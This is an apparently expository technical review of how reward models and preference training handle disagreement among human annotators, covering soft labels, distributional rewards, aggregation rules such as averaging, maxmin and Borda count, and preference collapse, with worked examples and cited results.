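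Even so, 0.65 is modest. Given one contested and one agreed pair, the best model would still rank the agreed pair as more contested about 35% of the time. Suppose a developer has 1,000 pairs, of which 250 are contested, and sets a threshold that wrongly flags a fifth of the agreed ones. If the model's scores for each kind of pair follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.65 means it would flag about 96 contested pairs and 150 agreed ones, missing more than 60% of the contested pairs. That may be good enough to choose examples for a person to check, but it's a poor basis for deciding automatically when an assistant should present several views.

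The extremes may be more reliable. Zhang and colleagues used the categorical model to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, and read the 50 that it rated most divisive. In 42% of them the dispute was about whether to comply or refuse, and in 16% the request was unclear.

Models that predict disagreement in other kinds of annotation are not much more impressive. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) covers ratings of offensive language and hate speech, among others. Nearly all its models detected variation with F1 scores above 0.6. F1 combines the share of cases a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct, and isn't directly comparable with AUROC. Predicted variance rose with actual variance, but the models understated the differences between items with low, medium and high disagreement.

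### What comparisons cannot show

Better training might not close this gap, because a record of which answer people preferred does not contain enough information. Suppose 65% of people prefer P to Q. Perhaps everyone rates Q at 5 out of 9, while 65% rate P at 9 and 35% rate it at 1. Or perhaps everyone rates P at 5, while 65% rate Q at 1 and 35% rate it at 9. The label is 65–35 in both cases, but P is the divisive answer in the first and Q in the second. Comparisons with other answers narrow the possibilities but don't always show which answer is divisive.

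Fang and colleagues prove a version of this for the mean-and-variance model. Multiplying every μ and σ by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to every μ, leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. Annotators compare only answers to the same question, so the scale could also differ between questions, and a large σ on one might mean no more than a small σ on another. Zhang and colleagues drew fixed boundaries between slight and significant preferences, which help set a common scale. This may be one reason their version did better.

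The solution in Fang and colleagues is to ask two more questions about each response, namely whether its value exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. This amounts to calling it bad, normal or good. If the thresholds are τ₁ and τ₂, and z₁ and z₂ are the points on a standard bell curve that correspond to the shares of people who say yes, then

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1$$

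With thresholds of −1 and 1, if 84% of people place an answer above the low threshold and 50% place it above the high one, its mean is 1 and its σ is about 2. If 98% rather than 84% place it above the low threshold, the mean is still 1 but σ is about 1, so the answer is less divisive.

Existing preference data rarely include such labels, so Fang and colleagues generated them using other reward models and language-model judges. They report consistent improvements on MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and two other collections, including in the assistants they trained with the resulting rewards. But if the extra labels come from another model's scores, σ may partly measure how predictable that model is rather than how much people differ.

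Categorical models have also developed further. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that gives a probability to each rating from 1 to 9, which it reads off the language model's own probabilities for writing those digits. The chance that A beats B is

$$\Pr(A \text{ over } B) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} p_A(i) \sum_{j<i} p_B(j)$$

and the loss is its negative logarithm. The best version averaged 74.2% across four benchmarks of reward models, against 71.3% for the strongest earlier system in the comparison. Replacing the loss with the Bradley–Terry loss cost between 1.1 and 2.1 percentage points, so the distribution helped to pick winners.

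The paper also claims that the model can represent disagreement between annotators, since its distribution can have several peaks. The benchmarks don't test this, because they measure whether the model picks the right winner and whether its confidence matches its accuracy. The training objective also pushes the winner of each comparison towards 9 and the loser towards 1. A wide distribution could mean that the model is uncertain, rather than that annotators disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues were careful to distinguish the two. The distributions they learn should stay wide even with unlimited data if people differ, whereas uncertainty from a shortage of data should disappear.

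*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports a more direct test. It compares many rewards sampled from its model for each response with the repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2. Reward distributions with several peaks were more common where annotators disagreed more. This is better evidence that the shape of the distribution reflects opinion, but it doesn't show how reliably the model could flag a single contested response.

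### Penalizing disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested a use for the learned spread. They used Anthropic's public preference data, in which annotators chose the more helpful response in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The combined data do not include the criterion used for each comparison, so differences in instructions appear as disagreement between annotators.

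The distributional models detected the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated r², the share of the variation in value that depends on the response, with the rest due to hidden context. For the mean-and-variance model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but 0.53 on the two combined. The corresponding figures for the categorical model were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. An r² therefore means little by itself, since 0.53 came from the combined data with one model and from the harmlessness data alone with the other.

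They also tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of an assistant. For each prompt, they checked whether the model scored a harmful response above a safe one. An ordinary reward model did so for 52.4% of prompts after training on helpfulness alone, 3.7% after harmlessness alone and 25.1% after both. But the model trained on harmlessness alone scored the more helpful of two ordinary answers higher only 49.5% of the time, which is about chance.

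A distributional reward model can score a response by the bottom of its range instead of its average. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the value that only 1% of the distribution falls below, which for a bell curve is about μ − 2.33σ. A harmful answer with a mean of 2 and a σ of 2 would score about −2.7. A safe answer with a mean of 1 and a σ of 0.5 would score about −0.2, so it would rank higher despite its lower mean.

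| Reward model, trained on both criteria | Harmful response preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, judged by average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, judged by bottom 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, judged by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, judged by bottom 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The categorical model roughly halved the ordinary model's rate, but its accuracy was two points lower. Both distributional models were worse than the ordinary model until the researchers applied the penalty. Recording disagreement therefore made the reward model safer only when the researchers also treated that disagreement as a warning. The experiment tested only reward models, so it doesn't show how an assistant trained on their scores would respond to a jailbreak.

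This penalty suits harmful requests, where a strong objection from one side is a good reason to hold back. On questions of opinion, it would favour whatever nobody dislikes very much. In the meat example, that is probably R, which only 15% of annotators rank last, compared with 35% for P and 50% for Q.

Modeling rewards as a bell curve can also hurt the people plural labels are meant to protect. Suppose information about the Pell Grant is worth −1 to the 80% of students who don't need it and 10 to the 20% who do. Its average value is 1.2 and its σ is 4.4, so a mean-and-variance model that learned both numbers correctly would put the bottom 1% at about −9. Judged by the bottom 1%, a bland answer worth exactly 0 to everyone would easily beat it, although no student values the grant information at less than −1. The bell curve is symmetric, so the model penalizes an answer that a minority badly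 needs as heavily as one that a minority finds appalling.

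## Whether plural labels weaken the training signal

A reward model can record some disagreement and still predict people's choices about as well as an ordinary one. The dilution objection concerns what the assistant learns from the reward model. Critics worry that soft labels produce smaller gaps between scores, keep annotators' mistakes along with their real disagreements, and cost more to collect.

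### Smaller score gaps

Suppose a share p of annotators prefer A to B, and let d be the gap between the two scores, r(A) − r(B). The Bradley–Terry model predicts that a share σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) will prefer A. Training on the soft label minimises

$$L(d) = -p \ln \sigma(d) - (1-p) \ln(1 - \sigma(d))$$

and the slope of this loss is simply the predicted share minus the actual one:

$$L'(d) = \sigma(d) - p$$

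Widening the gap therefore lowers the loss while the prediction is too low and raises it once the prediction is too high. The best gap is the one at which the two shares match:

$$d^* = \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For P against Q in the meat example, this is ln(0.65/0.35), the 0.62 given earlier. A hard label sets p to 1, so the slope is σ(d) − 1. This is negative at every gap, so training always pulls towards a wider one, though the pull weakens from 0.35 at a gap of 0.62 to 0.12 at 2 and 0.02 at 4. In practice the gap stops growing because developers stop training or penalize large scores.

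Whether a small gap matters depends on how the assistant's training uses it. Training usually rewards high scores and penalizes drift from the starting model, as it did for InstructGPT. If β is the weight of that penalty and π₀ is the starting model, the best trade-off is a policy π in which

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \, e^{(r(A) - r(B))/\beta}$$

Only the gap divided by β matters here. If soft labels made every gap five times smaller, the developer could make β five times smaller and get the same assistant. The table shows how often the assistant would choose A over B if the starting model wrote both equally often.

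| Share who prefer A | Best gap | Assistant chooses A, β = 1 | Assistant chooses A, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 73% |
| 65% | 0.62 | 65% | 96% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 100% | no limit | approaches 100% | approaches 100% |

With a light penalty, a 65–35 label is enough to make the assistant choose P over Q almost every time. Some training methods ignore the overall size of the gaps. For instance, group relative policy optimization scores several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the average score and divides by the spread, so multiplying every score by ten does not affect the result.

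Shrinking all the score gaps equally is therefore harmless. The concern is that contested preferences become small relative to everything else that affects the score. Suppose the reward model has accidentally learned to add 0.3 to longer answers. Soft labels train it to score R only 0.20 above P, so P would overtake R whenever P was the longer answer, whereas a gap of 2 from hard labels would keep R ahead. A defender of soft labels can reply that this error is less serious than most, since 45% of annotators preferred P. That reply is weaker when the majority cares much more than the minority, which vote shares do not show.

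Hard labels don't always give a strong signal either. In this example, the signal's strength depends on how the tie between Q and R is broken, not on how strongly people feel about meat. If the tie goes to Q, the majority labels form a cycle, so the best-fitting scores are all equal and the assistant learns nothing about which answer to prefer. If it goes to R, the gaps between scores can grow without limit.

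### Mistakes among the votes

In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue for removing noise before training. They reject the view that every response to a subjective question is equally valid, because some responses always come from inattention, unclear instructions or error. To reduce this noise, they recommend clear guidelines, practice rounds, short sessions, and small pilot studies in which researchers check whether the task caused each disagreement.

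How much disagreement to keep depends on the task. If annotators count how often a name appears in a document, there is one right answer, and any disagreement is an error. An ambiguous photograph allows some reasonable disagreement. Whether a remark is sexist depends on people's own beliefs, and Kraus and Kroll want developers to preserve disagreement on such questions. They also warn against instructions that force agreement. In one study they describe, researchers wrote such strict rules for rating violence on television that annotators agreed to put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a rating few viewers would have agreed with.

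How much a majority vote helps depends on the type of task. Suppose 20% of annotators click at random. A pair on which everyone else agrees will then split 90–10, and its best gap falls from unlimited to 2.20. A true 65–35 split becomes 62–38, and its gap falls from 0.62 to 0.49. A majority vote among five such annotators removes nearly all of the noise from the first pair, because it picks the right winner 99% of the time. It helps much less on a contested question. Even if nobody clicks at random, five annotators from a population that splits 65–35 will favor the less popular answer 24% of the time, and the hard label will not show that the vote was close.

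Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings do not express a preference at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and may answer quite differently a few months later. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of this in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people rated AI responses or the harmfulness of prompts on 100-point scales. One PRISM annotator rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

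In PRISM, the same person's ratings of identical or nearly identical material differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 cases. PluriHarms contained three pairs of prompts that worded the same request differently. An annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of 281 cases, though they were within 15 points in 71%. So most ratings were fairly consistent, but a sizeable minority depended on the wording or the moment. Ghafouri and colleagues also classified 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges. They judged that 57% of these reflected no preference and 32% reflected a preference that the annotator had made up on the spot.

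In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Random noise would instead pull every split towards 50–50 without changing the winner. The scale may explain part of this difference, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing anyone from a small panel can also change its verdict. If the pattern is real, it is as much a problem for hard labels as for soft ones, because the verdicts that changed were majority votes.

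Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking whether annotators answer repeated questions consistently, giving less weight to those who don't, and using plural methods for the preferences that remain, rather than returning to single labels. They accept that training on a weak preference can be reasonable, such as when someone chooses A in 75% of contexts. They say nobody yet knows whether this screening improves reward models. Their evidence comes from ratings of one item at a time, and they acknowledge that choosing between two concrete responses is sometimes easier.

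### The cost of several votes per pair

Estimating a 65–35 split reliably takes many votes. The standard error is about 24 percentage points with four annotators, 12 with 16, and 5 with 100. Four annotators would agree unanimously on about 19% of pairs on which the population is split 65–35, and the labels for those pairs would show no disagreement. Kraus and Kroll's general rule is that the more disagreement a researcher expects, the larger the sample must be. In their study of whether 50 questions called for a value judgment, they collected about 16 responses to each.

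Majority labels also need several votes per pair, so this cost is no reason to prefer them to soft labels. It is a reason to buy a single vote on each of many more pairs, as Ouyang and colleagues mostly did. A single vote looks like a hard label, but a reward model learns the same reward gap from many single votes that split 65–35 as from a 65–35 soft label. The votes can be on different pairs, as long as the model generalizes across similar pairs. A model that memorized each pair separately would treat each vote as a hard label. Much ordinary preference data is therefore already "diluted" in this sense.

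*Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) proves that when a classifier is trained on one randomly drawn annotator vote per item, the average gradient of the loss equals the gradient for the soft label. Training on single votes therefore differs from training on soft labels only in the extra randomness from the draw, which is greatest where annotators disagree most.

They then tested both methods on 10,000 small photographs that many people had sorted into ten categories. One group of networks trained on soft labels, a second trained on a newly drawn vote for each image on every pass through the data, and a third cycled through the recorded votes. To imitate a small budget, they also drew only 5 to 50 votes per image. The table shows how far each network's predictions were from the full set of human votes (the negative log-likelihood, where lower is better), averaged over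 five runs.

| Votes per image | Soft labels | Random vote each pass | Cycling through the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |

Individual votes did better in every comparison, but with only five runs, none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The advantage was larger for images whose few votes gave a poor estimate of the full distribution. This is probably because a network trained on soft labels is trained to match a rough estimate exactly, while changing the vote on each pass makes an exact match less likely. With all the votes, random draws and soft labels scored about the same (0.505 and 0.510), and majority labels did much worse (0.728).

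However, the vote has to keep changing. When the researchers kept the same random vote for 50 passes, the error rose from 0.503 to 0.669. A developer who has several votes per item and keeps only one at random risks a similar increase.

Developers can also get more information from each annotator. In *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. Most tweets had no more than three annotators, who also reported how confident they were. The researchers turned the votes and confidence ratings into soft labels and tested the classifiers on tweets that annotators had confidently agreed about. Macro-F1, which averages performance across categories, was 70.2 with ordinary majority labels, 73.1 with majority labels weighted by confidence, and 75.2 with the best soft labels. Most of the gain came from asking about confidence,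 which costs far less than hiring more annotators, though results varied a good deal between test splits.

### An experiment with assistants

Sorting photographs, which have a correct category, is very different from answering a question about meat. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test on assistants in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, each of whom rated five responses to gender-related prompts. Among other things, raters marked on a five-point scale how far they agreed that each response was toxic. This gave 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 responses, about three per response. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the responses, counting "agree" and "strongly agree" as different ratings.

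The researchers then prepared the ratings in five ways and used each version to train seven open models with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the model being trained. A response's score is the logarithm of how many times more likely the model has become to write it since training began, so DPO doesn't require a separate reward model. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1.

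| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity | Labels available for training |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 | 5,475 |
| Average the ratings, rounded to the nearest point | −0.229 | 1,761 |
| Most common rating, with ties broken at random | −0.158 | 1,761 |
| One randomly selected rating | −0.146 | 1,761 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 | about 260 |

The last column is calculated from the size of the dataset. Ali and colleagues do not report how many training pairs each version produced, and the actual numbers could be smaller, because a pair needs one response rated higher than the other.

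Training only on unanimous ratings may have done poorly largely because it kept only about one response in seven. This still matters for the dilution objection, because filtering out contested items is one obvious way to get a clean signal, and here it left very little to learn from. The amount of data explains less in the other comparisons. Averaging did about as well as keeping every rating, with only a third as many labels, and clearly better than using the most common rating, with the same number of labels.

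The five-point scale probably explains that gap. With about three raters, there is often no most common rating. If the ratings are 1, 2 and 4, majority voting picks one at random, whereas the average uses all three. This would explain why the "majority" version did hardly better than a single random rater. Ali and colleagues emphasize that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, but this result may not carry over to a choice between two responses, where ties are rarer.

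Some of the disagreement reflected who the raters were. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, and models trained on women's ratings were slightly less toxic than models trained on men's (a difference of 0.035). Random clicking would not produce this pattern. But raters of the same gender also disagreed a good deal with one another, so gender accounts for only a small part of the spread.

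The experiment is narrow. The prompts all concerned gender, and the starting models were mostly versions with their safety training removed, which left plenty of toxicity to reduce. Two experts checked the automated judge on only 50 responses and agreed with it 85% of the time. More importantly, the raters disagreed about how toxic a response was, while the experiment assumed that less toxicity was better. Combining several estimates of the same quality should strengthen the signal, but combining votes can weaken it when people disagree about which direction is better, as with meat. The experiment did not test that case.

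Keeping every rating did not clearly harm the models in other ways. Their accuracy on 1,000 general-knowledge questions changed by between −1.8 and +2.5 percentage points, a small change for a test of that size. A finer scale also helped. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with the five-point ratings and by 0.198 when the researchers reduced those ratings to agree or disagree and dropped the neutral ones.

### When the signal does weaken

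Studies of text classifiers can help show where any loss occurs by comparing contested items with agreed ones. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, trained classifiers on soft and majority labels for ambiguous photographs, the politeness of messages, and whether one sentence follows from another. Soft labels didn't reduce accuracy on any of the three tasks, and raised it from 51.8% to 55.3% on the last. Classifiers trained on soft labels also made predictions closer to the annotators' actual distribution. The paper reports an average improvement of 32% in closeness, but its own results for the three tasks are 13%, 16% and 32%, which average about 20%. The politeness data had fewer than seven annotators per message, so the benefit did not depend on very large panels. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial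 Political Discourse*, report preliminary results in the same direction for tweets with unstated arguments, with the largest gains on the tweets annotators disagreed on most.

But Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, found that overall scores can hide a drawback of soft labels. They collected 6,731 YouTube comments in three Arabic dialects and asked three native speakers of each dialect which comments were sexist. Training on soft labels left the classifiers' overall score about the same. It brought their predictions closer to the annotators' judgments on contested comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. Similarly, the reward models that Zhang and colleagues trained on every label became less decisive even about pairs where nobody had opposed the winner.

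This is the dilution the critics mean, but the loss function does not require it. A unanimous pair has p = 1 under either kind of label, so the best gap for it is still unlimited. The dilution probably occurs because one network has to fit all the pairs and cannot reliably distinguish the contested ones, so it makes cautious predictions about everything, including answers that are plainly better. The classifiers in Wu and colleagues improved on items that annotators agreed about, so dilution isn't inevitable, but a developer who uses soft labels should check the agreed pairs separately.

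The best training target, like the best behaviour, depends on what annotators disagree about. If two responses give different dates for the same event, the minority votes for the wrong date are noise, and a majority vote or a fact-check gives a better target than a 90–10 split. If the responses differ in tone or moral outlook, a small gap in votes accurately reflects people's preferences, and a hard label makes the assistant more confident than people are.

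Sometimes the candidate responses weaken the signal, not the labels, because language models often give the same answer in different wordings. Community Alignment compared 21 leading language models with 15,000 people in five countries and, as Ali and colleagues summarize it, found that the models' preferences varied much less than people's. If an assistant answers the question about meat with two slightly different versions of R, annotators with opposite views will split roughly 50–50 for trivial reasons. A soft label will record a gap of about zero, and a hard label will mark a winner more or less at random. Neither shows that the annotators disagree about meat, and more votes on the same pair won't help. Community Alignment proposes generating more varied candidates. If annotators compare P with Q, their choices can at least depend on their views.

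## One policy for people who want different things

If an assistant cannot tell its users apart, one policy has to serve all of them, even when the developer knows exactly how their opinions are distributed. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, add that one policy may be preferable even when the assistant can tell users apart, if a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. In either case, the developer needs a rule for turning many preferences into one policy.

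### Three rules

The table adds invented numbers to the meat example. Each number is how much a group values an answer, on a scale that all the groups share.

| Share of annotators | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 15% | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 35% | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 20% | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Average over everyone | 1.90 | 2.40 | 2.05 |
| Lowest value in any group | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A developer who maximizes average value would choose Q because its supporters care most about getting their answer, even though 65% of annotators prefer P to Q. A developer who protects the worst-off group would choose R, the only answer that every group values above zero. The assistant could also sample answers in proportion to support, so that users see P 45% of the time, Q 35% and R 20%. Borda count gave everyone P when the three answers appeared equally often as opponents, but none of these rules does.

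In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) apply the worst-off rule to language models. They fit several reward models with expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating which group the judgments came from and refitting each group's model. Then they train one assistant to raise the reward of whichever group is doing worst. In their main example, most people want positive film reviews and a minority want short ones. An assistant trained on a single pooled reward model wrote very positive reviews but ignored the preference for short ones. They also prove a lower limit on how badly pooled training must serve a group, and this limit rises as the group gets smaller and its preferences more distinctive.

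Film reviews are an easy case because the majority hardly minded the length and the minority hardly minded the tone, so a short, positive review satisfies everyone. No answer to the question about meat satisfies everyone, and in that case, under the rule, the group that is hardest to please decides for everyone else, however small it is.

### The case for the average

Shirali and colleagues argue for the average, based on what comparisons can reveal about a person's values. In the Bradley–Terry model, choices depend only on the gaps between values. Adding 2 to all three values of the 35% group would therefore not change its members' choices, and a developer could not tell from those choices which set of values was right. Every answer's average would rise by 0.7, so Q would still come first. But the lowest values would become 2 for P, 0 for Q and 1 for R, so the worst-off rule would switch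 from R to P, the answer the 35% group likes least.

They prove that, under mild conditions, a weighted sum of the groups' values is the only rule that ranks answers the same way whatever constants one adds to those values. This excludes the worst-off rule and Nash welfare, which multiplies the groups' values together. Weighting everyone equally gives the average, and they think any other weights would need a strong justification.

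The proof does not show that protecting the worst-off group is a bad idea. A developer could get a definite answer from the rule by fixing a zero point, for instance by measuring how much each group gains over a refusal, but comparisons cannot show where to put the zero. Averaging also requires an assumption, that a point of value means the same for everyone. In the Bradley–Terry model, a point measures how consistently someone chooses, and a person can be very consistent about something trivial. Shirali and colleagues accept that the choice of rule is a social and policy question, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

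The average does protect minorities who feel strongly. In another of their examples, 90% of people value one response at 1 and another at 0.5. The other 10% find the first response offensive and value it at −10, and value the second at 0.5. The offensive response wins about 56% of comparisons, so it also wins under Borda count, but its average value is −0.1, compared with 0.5 for the other response.

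### What anonymous votes hide

Ordinary training does not maximize the average. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO, like a pooled reward model, ranks responses by Borda count, and they illustrate the difference with the length of a summary. Suppose there are three equally common types of user:

| Type of user | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
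| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average and no type strongly wants it, but it wins under Borda count. When people choose between the medium and short summaries, for example, those who love short ones choose short 95% of the time, while the other two types choose medium 73% of the time, so medium gets 50.3% of the votes. The margin is small, but more data would not reverse it.

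Medium could still be the right answer. The worst-off rule would select it because every type values it at 1, while any mix of short and long summaries is worth 0 to the third type.

Shirali and colleagues also estimated values of this kind from 1,519 questions in surveys by the Pew Research Center. Changing how often each option appeared as an opponent changed the Borda ranking on 306 questions and the winner on 136. On one question about how likely people were to consider an electric car, Borda count picked an option that was the second or third preference of Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The option with the highest average value was "not at all likely", the first preference of Republicans. They chose this question as an illustration, so the results across all 1,519 are better evidence of how often the problem arises.

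A developer cannot avoid this problem by computing the average from anonymous votes. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that no method can reliably compute it, and Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any model in which the chance of choosing an answer varies continuously with its value. One of their proofs takes any population, multiplies everyone's values by 100 and adds enough indifferent people to make the original population 1% of the total. The averages stay the same, but the votes now split almost evenly. P would win 50.5% of comparisons with Q if all the original people always chose P, and 49.5% if they always chose Q. Larger multipliers bring both figures arbitrarily close to 50%, so no fixed amount of data is enough to tell the two populations apart.

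Knowing that two votes came from the same person helps a good deal in measuring how much people differ. Suppose P beats Q by 65 to 35. If each person picks P 65% of the time, two separate votes by one person will both favour P about 42% of the time. If 65% of people always pick P and the rest never do, both votes will favour P 65% of the time. Shirali and colleagues use paired votes to estimate how much the types of people differ, then use that estimate to correct DPO approximately. When types differ a lot, the vote is closer to 50–50 than the average values imply, so the corrected method gives a larger estimate of the gap in average value from the same vote. In a small simulation, ordinary DPO favoured responses in the middle of the range, whereas the corrected version favoured the same responses as the best policy.

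### Learning only from unanimous pairs

If every type votes on every pair, Shirali and colleagues can train an assistant directly and, given enough data, reach the policy that maximizes the average. But their method uses only the pairs on which all the types agree.

If a type's values for A and B differ by Δ, the Bradley–Terry model gives odds of e^Δ that it chooses A. Multiplying the odds for all the types gives

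$$\frac{\Pr(\text{all choose A})}{\Pr(\text{all choose B})} = e^{\Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_n}$$

so the unanimous votes reveal the sum of the gaps, and therefore the average. For short against medium summaries, the gaps are −1, 3 and −1, which add up to 1. Unanimous votes therefore favour short by about 2.7 to 1, even though medium narrowly wins the ordinary vote. However, the three types agree on only 9.4% of these comparisons, and the method discards the other 90.6%.

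Shirali and colleagues prove that a direct method cannot do better. With more than three types, any loss that leads to the best policy has to ignore every pair with a split vote. The proof covers losses that depend on the responses only through how likely the assistant and its starting model are to write them. Roughly, the frequency of a particular split depends on each type's own gap, but a direct method has only the average gap. This weakens the case that plural labels would improve the training signal by themselves, because the method cannot use the contested pairs.

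They tested the idea on Llama-3-8B with simulated users who liked long, short or medium-length texts. The model trained on unanimous labels agreed with the average on 71.7% of test pairs, compared with 67.4% for DPO on anonymous votes. Reward models improved from 89.6% to 93.9%. But to get these labels, they redrew the simulated votes on each pair until all three agreed, so the test did not measure how much is lost by discarding data. If agreement were as rare as in the summary example, redrawing would take about 32 votes per pair, and real annotators might simply repeat their answers.

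A developer can avoid this waste by training a reward model for each type, averaging their scores and using the averages to relabel the comparisons for ordinary training. This uses every vote and aims at the right target. However, it requires training and storing one more model for each type, and with ten equally common types each model would learn from a tenth of the votes. Sorting annotators into types is also difficult. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that annotators who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply.

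### How soft labels can still produce one answer

As noted earlier, a 65–35 label can still make an assistant choose P almost every time if the penalty for drift is light. For any soft label, the best trade-off gives

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where p is the share who prefer A, β is the weight of the penalty and π₀ is the starting model. Suppose the starting model writes P and Q equally often. With β = 1, the odds of P over Q are 1.86 to 1, which matches the 65–35 split. With β = 0.1, the odds are about 490 to 1, and the assistant almost always argues that eating meat is wrong.

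*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set the weight on the KL penalty between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, even a 51–49 split in preferences becomes about 55 to 1 in the model's outputs.

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term preference collapse for the extreme case, in which the assistant virtually disregards minority preferences. They attribute it to the starting model. Even with β = 1, the assistant matches people's preferences only if the starting model was equally likely to write each response. If the starting model wrote Q nine times as often as P, an assistant trained on the same 65–35 label would write P only 17% of the time. When they drew pairs of responses from two small language models, one response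 was usually far more probable than the other, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is responsible, because longer responses are generally less probable.

Xiao and colleagues replace the penalty with a reward for variety, so that the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to e^r, where r is its score. Without the pull of the starting model, however, the smaller model, OPT-1.3B, produced unreadable text. Its perplexity, which is generally lower for more natural writing, was about 2,344, against about 7 with standard training. The researchers therefore rewarded variety only among responses that the starting model was reasonably likely to write. The distance between the assistant's preferences and the reward model's then fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. These distances compare the assistant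 with its reward model, not with people. As a side effect, the average response from Llama-2-7B grew from 108 tokens to 254.

Slocum and colleagues keep both influences but weight them separately, so that a developer can increase variety without abandoning the starting model. In theory, the right weight on variety restores the 65–35 split, apart from the starting model's bias, but in practice quality fell at that setting and a compromise worked best. They suggest that noise may be one reason. Annotators disagree on 37% of the comparisons in the dataset they used, apparently often at random. When disagreement is random, exaggerating the majority's preference corrects mistakes much as a majority vote would.

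Collapse is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that whether the best policy is more concentrated than people's own answers depends on the reward, the starting model and the target. For example, a weight of 2 would flatten the 65–35 split to about 58–42. Limited data and imperfect training can also make an assistant repetitive, so repetition alone does not prove the objective is at fault.

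### Sampling answers in proportion to support

Sorensen and colleagues define distributional pluralism relative to a chosen population. A model has this property if it is as likely to give each answer to a question as the population is.

Preference labels record which answers people would rather read, which may differ from the answers they would give. Someone who would say that eating meat is fine may still prefer to read R.

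Pairwise shares do not determine the proportions either. The scores fitted to the meat example were 0.13 for P, 0.07 for R and −0.20 for Q. Making each answer's probability proportional to e^r, as Xiao and colleagues do, gives P 38% of the time, R 35% and Q 27%, but the actual favourites split 45% for P, 20% for R and 35% for Q. The number of wordings also matters. If the assistant could choose between ten versions of P and one of Q, it would argue for P about 14 times as often as for Q.

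Halpern, Micha and colleagues replace the single reward model with an ensemble, a small set of reward models that each have their own weight. They call an ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for any two responses, the combined weight of the reward models that score one higher equals the share of annotators who prefer it. The method requires soft labels but not annotators' identities. In the meat example, four reward models that follow the four groups' rankings, weighted 30%, 15%, 35% and 20%, would be perfectly calibrated.

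But five reward models that follow the five groups in the other invented population would also fit the pairwise shares, which are the same in both populations even though the favourites differ. An assistant that picked a reward model at random and gave its top answer would choose R 20% of the time with the four models and 30% of the time with the five. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that many mixtures fit the same shares, and aim only to find one.

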